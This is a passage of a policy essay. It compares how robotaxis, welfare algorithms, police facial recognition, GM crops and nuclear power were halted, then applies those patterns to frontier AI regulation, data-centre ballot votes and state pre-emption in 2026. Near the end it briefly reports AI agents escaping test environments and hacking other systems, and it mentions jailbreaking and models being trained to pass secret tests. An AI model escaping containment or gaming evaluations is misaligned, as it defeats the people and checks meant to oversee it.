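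Political weight is the most debatable of these codes. Someone could reasonably code Cruise's victims as having high political weight, because the whole city was exposed to the cars, but the contrast with New Orleans would remain.

### What the comparison suggests

Deployments were halted faster where a regulator could withdraw a permit. The DMV suspended Cruise 22 days after the accident, while the halts to SyRI and Robodebt took years. But every permit in the table belongs to a robotaxi company, so we can't tell from the table how much of the speed is due to permits rather than to other differences between cars and software. Comparing pairs of episodes that involve the same technology is more informative.

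Cruise and Waymo both had permits and both caused visible harm, but Waymo lost only its freeway access. Waymo had far more riders, and a regulator may hesitate to strand them. The DMV had also gained the power to impose partial restrictions since 2023, and nobody accused Waymo of hiding an injury. Either of these last two differences could explain the milder response on its own.

San Francisco and New Orleans both passed bans that police could easily get round, but only New Orleans reversed its ban, after a surge in killings and a campaign by the mayor. San Francisco's police had to report their requests to the supervisors each year, while New Orleans had dropped a similar requirement from its first ordinance, but this difference doesn't explain the reversal.

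Robodebt and the Universal Credit model both affected people with little political influence. A Robodebt victim received a demand for a specific sum and could ask a tribunal to check the arithmetic, but someone whose Universal Credit advance is delayed or refused may not know that a model flagged the request. Visible harm therefore seems to matter partly because it gives people something to challenge. Robodebt also did much more damage, which gave lawyers a stronger reason to bring a case.

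New York and Milwaukee are the best evidence that organised opposition can work even when no accident has occurred. However, in New York the law already favoured the opponents, and in Milwaukee the police chief chose to give way.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Three theories about the timing of regulation offer different explanations for these outcomes. The oldest comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science, who argued in 1980 that people know too little about a new technology's harms to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to the vested interests that grow up around a technology.

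The dilemma predicts that early halts will cause little loss but be hard to justify, and that late ones will be justified but hard to achieve. New York's early halt fits this prediction because no rider there had a paid robotaxi service to lose. In London, a halt would now be hard to achieve because the police have trained staff, cameras and hundreds of arrests to defend. Robodebt also fits, since an earlier halt would have left the government with much less money to refund.

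The Waymo restriction doesn't fit the pattern well, because the service was already large when California took its cars off the freeways. A permit lets officials keep some control after a technology has spread. But the DMV has not tried to remove Waymo from city streets, which would be a much harder test of that control.

In the welfare cases, official advisers and claimants' representatives knew enough to object early but lacked the power to stop the systems, so the dilemma's claim about early ignorance fits these cases poorly.

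*Social Control of Technological Risks* improves the theory by considering knowledge and control separately. Civil aviation is too complicated for engineers to predict every failure, but a fairly small number of technically competent organisations operate it, so regulators can require several layers of protection and learn from small faults. Robotaxis are similar because a few companies run whole fleets. Facial recognition is much harder to control because any detective can request a search by email.

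The same article warns that technologies without clear boundaries, such as AI and genetically modified organisms, are easy to regulate clumsily. New Orleans had this problem on a small scale when its police department argued that sending someone a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition.

Collingridge did not conclude that control was hopeless. Genus and Stirling list several remedies, including keeping alternatives available, making decisions easier to correct, and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Smart Check shows how this can work. Amsterdam kept its caseworkers on the job, so it could drop the model without interrupting anyone's benefits.

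### Punctuated equilibrium

Political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory in which policy barely changes for long periods and then changes abruptly. In *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) start from the fact that governments can attend to only a few issues at once and leave the rest to small communities of specialists. A single interest that dominates such a community has a "policy monopoly", which rests on an institution in charge of the issue and a favourable public image.

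A monopoly can collapse when critics give the issue a new image or take it to a different institution, such as a court or legislature. Newcomers join in, the press covers the dispute, and the coverage attracts more newcomers. In the late 1960s, for example, press coverage of crime, public concern about it and congressional hearings all rose together. Federal spending on crime and justice then doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. New laws and agencies can preserve a change like this after public attention fades.

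Robodebt fits this account fairly well. The government could ignore individual tribunal rulings, but a test case took the dispute to the Federal Court. A scheme that ministers had presented as recovering overpayments came to look like unlawful debt collection. SyRI also ended when its opponents took it to court. In New Orleans, rising crime changed how facial recognition was seen, from secret surveillance to a tool against murder.

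The cases give less support to the prediction that such changes will last. New Orleans reversed its ban within 19 months, and Dutch officials continued neighbourhood investigations after the SyRI ruling. Cruise's suspension was abrupt, but it is only weak evidence for the theory because the same agency acted under powers it already had.

The London police case fits the theory least well. Opponents twice took live facial recognition to a new institution, the courts, and won an important appeal in 2020, but police use kept growing. Defenders of the theory could answer that the break has not come yet. Baumgartner and colleagues also accept that reform often fails after an issue reaches the political agenda. These answers are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to refute because it doesn't specify how long the stable period should last.

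The theory's predictions also depend on the country. *Punctuations, Institutions, and the Diversity of Nuclear Power* notes that countries often reacted very differently to the same nuclear shock and calls the theory useful but incomplete.

### The public as a thermostat

Neither of these theories explains what people want after new rules arrive. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, proposes that demand for more of a policy, R, is the gap between the level people prefer, P\*, and the level they have, P:

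R = P\* − P

The change in demand is therefore

ΔR = ΔP\* − ΔP.

Suppose people want robotaxi rules of strictness 7 on a ten-point scale and the current rules are at 3, so demand for stricter rules is 4. If the state raises the rules to 6, demand falls to 1, even though nobody has changed their mind about the cars.

Wlezien tested the model on American government spending, using surveys that asked whether the country was spending too much or too little. When Congress approved more money for defence, public support for further increases fell, and the same pattern held across a set of social programmes. Wlezien expected this response only where policy was clear and prominent enough for people to notice a change.

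San Francisco fits the model loosely. Support for allowing driverless cars rose by 23 points in the two years after September 2023, a period that included Cruise's suspension. But the polls measured support for allowing the cars, not whether people thought the rules were too weak, and voters may simply have come to like Waymo. Mayor Lurie also asked for stricter rules in July 2026, within weeks of the new emergency requirements taking effect, which counts against the model.

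Lurie's request doesn't refute the model, because the gridlock on July 4 could have raised the strictness people wanted by more than the rules had tightened. Researchers can't observe P\* directly, so they could explain almost any result by saying that it had changed. Wlezien dealt with this by using Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union as a separate indicator of how much defence they wanted. A study of robotaxis could use the number of reported incidents in the same way, along with a yearly survey question about whether regulation is too strict or too weak.

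Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, find that the thermostatic model holds on issues where the two main American parties regularly disagree. Most people don't follow policy closely, but they know which party holds the White House and can infer from that which way policy is moving. Atkinson and colleagues argue that people lack this cue when the parties don't take consistent sides. Neither party has settled its position on robotaxi jobs or pre-emption, so the model may not apply to those issues yet. It is even less useful for welfare risk scores, because people can't react to a policy they have never heard of.

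### Europe's halt on GM crops

Older technologies provide a longer record for testing these patterns. *The EU-US Dispute over Regulation of Genetically Modified Organisms* (Peterson, 2010) reports that European rules on genetically modified (GM) crops were very similar to American ones in 1990. In 1996 people learned that they could catch a fatal brain disease from beef. The cattle were not genetically modified, but the scare damaged confidence in the regulators who were also responsible for GM food.

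Austria banned a variety of GM maize in February 1997, using a clause that let countries reject crops the EU had approved. By 2000, six countries had used the clause 12 times. Food companies including Nestlé and Unilever announced that they would stop using GM ingredients, and supermarkets such as Sainsbury's and Carrefour stopped selling them. Meanwhile, the European Commission stopped approving new crops.

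Most accounts, including FoodIngredientsFirst's *EU loses GM foods ruling*, date the halt from 1998 to May 2004, when limited approvals resumed. The World Trade Organization (WTO, 2006) found that a general moratorium had existed in practice from June 1999 to August 2003. August 2003 is only the month in which the WTO set up the panel to examine the complaint by the United States, Canada and Argentina.

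The halt on GM crops is evidence that permits matter. Producers needed approval for each new crop, so officials could stop new ones by not approving them. Few European shoppers would miss the products, and because everyone eats, anyone could see themselves as a possible victim. This gave opponents great political weight. The halt was also hard to get around because large retailers were refusing GM food too.

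The European moratorium on GM crops suggests that a halt doesn't need visible harm. Opponents feared for health and the environment, but there were no identifiable victims like the pedestrian whom Cruise's car dragged. *The interplay between societal concerns and the regulatory frame on GM crops* (2007) describes how public opposition contributed to the moratorium and to repeated revisions of the rules. This halt is stronger evidence than Milwaukee's that distrust can stop a technology, because it covered a whole continent's market and lasted for years.

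Consumers could also refuse to buy GM products, a power that welfare claimants lack. Earlier approvals stayed valid during the halt, but American exports of GM maize to the EU fell from about $211 million in 1997 to $200,000 in 2005. Soybean exports fell by 78%, from $2.3 billion to $511 million.

Punctuated equilibrium fits best of the three theories. GM food acquired a frightening image, opponents took the issue to national governments, and the stricter approach outlasted the halt. The EU told the WTO (2010) that it had authorised 34 GM products since the panel began, while the United States complained that approvals had stalled again that August. The EU did not adopt a simpler route for some gene-edited plants until June 2026. That route covers plants equivalent to conventionally bred ones (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, 2026),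 while other gene-edited plants stay under the GM rules (European Parliament, *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture*, 2026).

Collingridge's dilemma only partly fits the European case. Control was easier before Europeans depended on the crops, as the dilemma predicts, but uncertainty about the crops' effects became a reason for control rather than the obstacle it describes. European regulators required companies to show that a crop was safe, while American regulators had to show that it was unsafe.

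The evidence for the thermostat model is mixed. Eurobarometer's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2005* shows that an index of European optimism about biotechnology fell steeply from 1991 to 1999, then returned to its 1991 level by 2005. Nanowerk reports that the index had fallen again by 2010, after approvals had resumed. Optimism therefore rose while the EU was restricting GM crops and fell after it relaxed the restrictions, as the model predicts. But "biotechnology" includes medicines, and optimism about it is not the same as satisfaction with the rules. GMWatch, a site that campaigns against GM crops, reports in its article *Eurobarometer* that support for GM food itself fell from 1996 to 2010. If that is right, the restrictions did not reassure people about the food.

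### America's nuclear regulator

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted nuclear power in the United States and regulated its safety. During the 1960s, critics increasingly called its rules too weak on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's own history, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on separating the two jobs. In their official history, Wellock and Boyle (2025) date the law to October 11, 1974, and explain that a new energy research agency took over other parts of the AEC.

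Nuclear power had most of the features that make control easy. Plants needed licences, and nobody could secretly run a reactor without one. Yet the federal government also promoted the industry, which gave the Atomic Energy Commission a reason to be lenient. Separating promotion from regulation changed who had the power to stop a plant, while the technology stayed in use. None of the eleven AI episodes has ended with a new overseer for a technology already in use, though Britain's promised regulator for police facial recognition would be one.

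The reform came five years before the country's best-known nuclear accident, the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, so stronger oversight did not require a disaster. The industry's supporters also wanted the change, which may have helped. A regulator with no duty to promote nuclear power could reassure the public in a way the AEC no longer could, although some supporters may have cared more about the new research agency.

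The split fits punctuated equilibrium very well, but this is weak support for the theory because Baumgartner and Jones used nuclear power to develop it. In their account, the industry's image changed from economic progress and expertise to danger and environmental damage. GM crops are a fairer test because Baumgartner and Jones published the main work on the theory in 1993, before Europe's halt began.

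Collingridge also relied heavily on nuclear power as the leading example of a technology that society could not control. *Social Control of Technological Risks* disputes this, pointing out that Three Mile Island exposed the public to so little radiation that the projected number of deaths is zero. The article credits strict, overlapping safeguards but acknowledges that the United States still has no sound solution for its most dangerous waste. A good safety record doesn't show that the public accepted the plants. Testing the thermostat model would require surveys from before and after 1974 that asked Americans whether nuclear regulation was too weak.

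### How far to trust the comparison

Eleven episodes are too few to separate the effects of six features. Even if each feature had only two values, the table could cover at most 11 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations. Several features also tend to occur together. The police systems all lack permits and mostly cause hidden harm, so a reader could attribute the outcome to either feature. The codes also depend on judgement, and knowing how an episode ended may influence how someone codes it.

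The whole table, like the welfare cases, is biased towards known failures, because courts, journalists and campaigners brought most of the episodes to light. The table may therefore exaggerate how often hidden harm leads to a halt. A better sample would start from procurement records and follow every system a government bought, whether or not it became controversial.

The outcomes also overlap. New Orleans counts as a reversed ban, but its police also went beyond the looser rules that followed. A court ended SyRI, but similar work continued under another name. Cruise's suspension lasted until GM closed the service, so the table can't show how long the DMV would have kept it. Several other cases are still going on. Milwaukee's moratorium, for example, could become a permanent ban or end after a short pause.

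The largest gap in this comparison is that none of the governments in the table held a binding vote among the people affected before introducing the system. Residents who had voted for robotaxis might have forgiven a serious accident, or they might have been just as angry. To find out, a state could hold binding votes first in a randomly chosen half of the cities where companies wanted to operate, and admit the cars to the other half without a vote. After three years, researchers could compare complaints, restrictions and trust in the two groups, including the cities that voted no.

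## Frontier AI: which parts of the pattern carry over

No government has asked its people to vote on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. But in November 2026, voters in dozens of American towns decided whether to restrict data centres, which house the computers that train and run these models. Federal officials, state governments, courts and the European Commission make the other main decisions about frontier AI.

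### Widespread use and widespread concern

More than a billion people use AI. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees said they used it at work at least a few times a year and 16% said they used it daily, according to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026).

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, soon after ChatGPT became popular. It was still 50% in 2025, when only 10% were more excited than concerned. But Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also rose, from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

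As with robotaxis, these surveys are better evidence of persistent distrust than of a steady decline in trust. They came before the events of 2026, which may have changed opinion. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the public's "increasing distrust of AI" but gives no figures.

Most Americans want rules on AI, but most also doubt that the government will regulate it effectively. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. In a 2024 Pew survey, about six in ten had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about as many doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

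Like the robotaxi polls, these surveys measure a legitimacy deficit only indirectly, because none includes a question about who has the right to authorise a model.

### Data centres and the local vote

A data centre needs land, electricity and often water, so a company usually needs local permission to build one. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centres on 40 of the 41 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*).

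Ohio had some of the clearest results. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages to restrict very large data centres. All ten passed, several with more than 70% of the vote. Some measures across Ohio rejected a project that a company had already proposed, while others came before any developer arrived.

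These votes meet the definition of public consent better than anything in the robotaxi or police cases, because the people who would live near the buildings voted and could reject them before construction. However, 40 out of 41 overstates national opposition, because such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Nearly all of the more than 19,000 cities, towns and villages in the United States held no vote on the subject.

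It is also unclear how much the votes had to do with AI. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, reports that voters raised electricity costs and local control, while Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution. A resident who uses a chatbot every day could vote against a data centre that would raise their electricity bill without contradicting themselves.

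Refusing a data centre doesn't give a town any control over the models. The company can build in another county, and people in the town can still use the same chatbot. A statewide halt would be harder to avoid. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both called for a pause in data centre construction, and Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet. If several large states halted construction, the companies would have less computing power or would pay more for it. But Ruddock cautions that statewide races are rarely decided by one issue, so the governors' victories are much weaker evidence of what voters think about data centres than the local measures are.

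### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

The federal government has the most direct control over the release of American models. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to set up a review process. It works roughly as follows:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well a model can carry out or assist cyberattacks.
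2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

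The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may wait longer than that. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this process to create mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department went outside the framework and used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company then shut both models off for everyone. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the restriction covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, and would have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government said it feared that hostile users could get around the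 models' safeguards against misuse, which is known as "jailbreaking".

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by July 1 both models were back. Anthropic promised to let the government test future models before release and to assign research teams to its security concerns. It also said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

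On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress.

Commentators including the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026) have concluded that this is licensing in all but name. The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By October it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had seen it and whether developers could share models with foreign governments (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

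California's robotaxi permits show what is missing:

| | California's robotaxi permits | Federal review of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A state statute and published rules | A voluntary framework, with export controls in the background |
| Test the product must pass | Published requirements and a safety case | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| How a company can object | It can request a hearing, which the state must hold within 21 days | Unclear |
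| What the public learns | The grounds for a suspension | What officials and companies choose to disclose |

According to an article in Just Security, a legal website, courts would quickly block a mandatory permit scheme unless it had a basis in statute. That may be right, but a developer would have to be willing to sue. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have endangered the sale. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best products. Companies in this position may accept a restriction they could defeat in court.

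The sudden withdrawal in June is poor evidence that public distrust leads to sudden bans. The government acted over security fears, and there is no sign that public anger forced it to. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions the suspicion that officials were really continuing a feud with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The feud is well documented, but it doesn't establish why the Commerce Department acted. The Center for American Progress, although very critical of the administration, accepts that the restrictions may have been legitimate.

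The secrecy could still allow favouritism. The Center for American Progress imagines officials naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it. Smaller developers have a more immediate complaint. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview.

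Stigler would have expected established firms to benefit from such rules. But proving capture would require evidence that those firms sought the secrecy, and one of the largest had just lost its two best models for nearly three weeks.

### Could a hasty ban damage safety oversight?

Transformer calls the June shutdown "arbitrary" but notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases. So someone who cares a great deal about AI safety could still oppose a hasty ban.

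A ban can take a model away from the people who use it for defence. Anthropic had first released Mythos to a limited group, and the executive order envisages rural hospitals and community banks getting access to such models to protect their systems. Shutting the model off stopped any such defensive work as well as the attacks the government feared. If Anthropic had kept the models running only for Americans, it would have had to lock out its foreign staff, possibly including people who test the models for dangerous behaviour.

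Fear of losing a product may also discourage honesty. The process that led to the executive order began in April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. A developer that expects to lose its product after such an announcement has a reason to test less thoroughly or reveal less. An AI company under pressure could leave out important information, as Cruise did.

Finally, users who lose a model may switch to one that nobody can withdraw, with weaker safeguards.

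The reply is that oversight is not worth much without the power to stop a system. Without that power, official warnings about welfare algorithms had little effect for years. The June shutdown should also give the government more information in future, since Anthropic afterwards promised early access to its models. And a regulator can give companies a reason to be honest by penalising concealment as well as the fault itself, as the DMV did with Cruise.

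On balance, the argument is strong against halts that follow no known criteria, but weak against the power to halt itself. A federal order could avoid much of the damage by closing a model to the public while letting safety researchers and selected defenders continue to use it, just as Waymo may still test on California's freeways. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

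Nobody has yet measured whether the shutdown made developers less open. Researchers could compare how much developers disclosed about dangerous capabilities in the year before June 2026 and the year after. They would have to allow for changes in the models, because a more capable model has more dangers to report.

### After release: European regulators and American courts

European law sets out powers over frontier models much more clearly. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). The delay to the EU's rules for high-risk systems did not postpone these powers.

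The first serious test may come soon. On December 4 Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems. Some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption may protect such tests. If they are right, the Commission would have strong power over finished products but little over the experiments in which these accidents happened.

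The United States relies more on lawsuits after harm occurs. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, as Florida's had in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

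The lawsuits could provide compensation, which is what the federal framework most obviously lacks. State attorneys general also have more money and legal staff than most families. But the cases will probably take years, as the case against SyRI did, and the models in the complaints may be obsolete by the time a judge rules.

### Who may regulate: the fight over state laws

Attorneys general can sue under general consumer protection law, but some states have also written laws specifically for AI. The Trump administration has spent a year trying to override them, without a statute that does so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) traces its main moves:

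- In December 2025 an executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.
- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law could override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.

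The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to cancel state laws. No court has settled the question. Six months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI, many were increasingly doing so, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

Colorado retreated from its 2024 AI Act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on notifying people. EPIC says the change removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have influenced Colorado's legislators, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

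Congress has the clearest power to override the states and has not used it. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026; GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026).

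The two then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, but states could still regulate the companies and people who use the models. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee and none had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

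On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan proposed changing the FRONTIER Act to "floor preemption", under which federal law replaces only the state rules that are weaker than its own. An ordinary override would replace stronger state rules too. If the federal law gave developers 15 days to report a serious incident, a floor would let a state keep a three-day limit but not a 30-day one.

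Many comparisons would be harder. If a state required faster reports from fewer companies, for example, someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Still, a floor would preserve much more local control than the SELF DRIVE Act would for robotaxis, since states could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

### What the industry's election money achieved

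Technology companies and investors tried to influence who would make these decisions. They gave mainly to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Donors to the largest AI network, Leading the Future, included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, wants more regulation.

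The Intercept analysed the federal records in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million (42%) went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state AI bill. Bores lost the primary in June, but told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

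The general election went badly for the industry. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including in South Carolina, where the PACs made their biggest bet. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counts AI and cryptocurrency groups together. Their side had lost nine of the 12 competitive races decided by the next morning, and the groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Their overall win rate means very little because, as *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) points out, they won every race that was already safe.

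White's totals are probably better evidence about cryptocurrency than about AI. The Intercept found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Democrats also did well in the election, so many of these Republicans might have lost even without any connection to AI.

The money may still have had an effect despite these defeats. Leading the Future still had $34 million in late October, and a legislator thinking of writing an AI bill will remember what happened to Bores. This influence is hard to measure because its main result would be bills that nobody introduces. But the industry did not get the Congress it spent money to elect. Data centres also lost in Ohio, where an affiliate of Leading the Future had spent heavily. Voters decide the issue directly in ballot measures, which may make it harder for advertisers to change the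 subject.

### What is different about frontier AI

Five differences affect how far the earlier cases apply.

Most people who use a chatbot choose to, unlike benefit claimants or pedestrians under a police camera. Over a billion users would notice if the models disappeared, so a general ban would be much harder to impose than Cruise's suspension was. But only the user gets to choose. When an employer feeds a job applicant's CV into a model, the applicant has no more say than Amsterdam's benefit claimants had.

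**Copying.** Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours because it ran on computers the company controlled. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that developers lose control once the weights are published, and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government a narrow path to regulating these models. Models on a company's servers resemble robotaxis, which a regulator can take off the road. Open-weight models are closer to facial recognition in Austin, which officers could still use through a colleague in another town.

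**National security.** Unlike robotaxis, frontier models might affect the balance of power between countries, which gives the federal government a reason both to restrict them and to speed them up. Under the June order, officials are told to promote AI and to guard against it, much as the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote and regulate nuclear power. National security also gives officials a reason for secrecy that a welfare office doesn't have.

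**Victims.** Harm is usually hard to trace to a particular model. Someone who loses a job opportunity or falls for a scam may never learn that AI was involved. Chatbots are a partial exception, because saved conversations can show the model's replies to someone before a suicide or an act of violence. This may help explain why the states' lawsuits concern chatbots.

**Developers who ask for rules.** Anthropic hopes its arrangement with the government will become the basis of "systematic rules for the whole industry". Waymo also accepts some regulation, but few companies ask for the government to be able to block their own products. Anthropic may be sincere and still benefit, because a large company can afford audits that would strain a small competitor. Its request should not count as evidence of regulatory capture until someone has compared the resulting rules with what the public needed.

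These differences make the following predictions less certain than similar predictions about robotaxis. Each depends on a condition, and they could fail in different ways.

### Prediction 1: opposition will gather where people have a vote

If towns keep their power over data centres, organised opposition to AI will concentrate on those buildings more than on the models. A resident who worries about AI can do very little about a model's release, but can sign a petition against a nearby data centre. New York's drivers could block robotaxis, while San Diego's council could only make a request.

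The best counterargument is that these campaigns have little to do with AI. Residents might fight an aluminium smelter just as hard if it used as much electricity. Comparing the campaigns with local votes on other large industrial projects would help to tell the two explanations apart. The prediction would be wrong if most local restrictions on data centres failed in the November 2028 elections while national concern about AI was still at its 2025 level.

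### Prediction 2: halts to popular models will be short

If the federal government withdraws a widely used model, the model will probably return within weeks or a few months. Fable and Mythos came back in under three weeks. California also let Waymo, which had many riders, stay on city streets. Cruise never came back, but it had far fewer customers and its owner chose to close it.

Europe's halt on new GM crops is the main reason to doubt the prediction. It lasted for years, partly because shoppers could easily buy other food. AI users can also switch to a rival's model, so officials could keep a single company's product off the market without angering many people for long. An accident much worse than any so far could change what the public will tolerate. A federal order that kept a leading American developer's main model from the general public for six months would refute the prediction.

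### Prediction 3: Congress will not override the states for nothing

If Congress overrides state laws on frontier developers, it will replace those laws with federal duties. The SELF DRIVE Act would have required a safety case from robotaxi makers and still stalled. The FRONTIER Act already includes audits, and one of its sponsors now wants to keep stronger state laws in force. Democrats will control the House from January, and most Americans wanted more regulation in the latest polling.

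But the administration may not need Congress. Lawsuits and the threat of losing federal money could persuade states to weaken their laws one at a time, and Colorado may already be an example. Supporters could also attach a simple override of state laws to a large bill that legislators feel obliged to pass. The prediction fails if, by the end of 2028, Congress bars states from regulating frontier developers without requiring them to report incidents, submit to audits or meet some comparable duty.

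### Prediction 4: outsiders will expose the failures of a secret review

If the federal framework stays unpublished, the public will first learn of its serious mistakes from journalists, courts, researchers or the companies, not from the reviewers. Reporters exposed New Orleans's live alerts, and a lawsuit ended SyRI. In both cases, the people running the system had little reason to publicise its faults.

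The comparison may be unfair to the federal reviewers. The National Security Agency has far more technical expertise than a city council or a welfare office, and publishing its tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Reviewers who work in secret could still be competent and strict. But they could keep the tests secret and still publish how many models they had examined, delayed and refused. The prediction would be wrong if they did so by the end of 2027 and were also the first to disclose a dangerous fault that their review had missed.

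### Prediction 5: familiarity will not end the demand for rules

If AI use keeps growing and no major new law passes, Americans will want regulation about as much as they do now. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, people who had ridden in a self-driving car were as keen as others for communities to have a say. The share of Americans concerned about AI in general stayed close to 50% from 2023 to 2025, while AI use spread.

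San Francisco is the best evidence against this prediction. Many voters there came to support robotaxis within two years, and people who find a chatbot useful every day could change their minds in the same way. The prediction applies only if no major new law passes because, on Wlezien's thermostat model, such a law could reduce demand for more rules without any rise in trust. Without such a law, the prediction would be wrong if the share of Americans who want safety rules, even if that means slower development, fell from 80% to below 65%.
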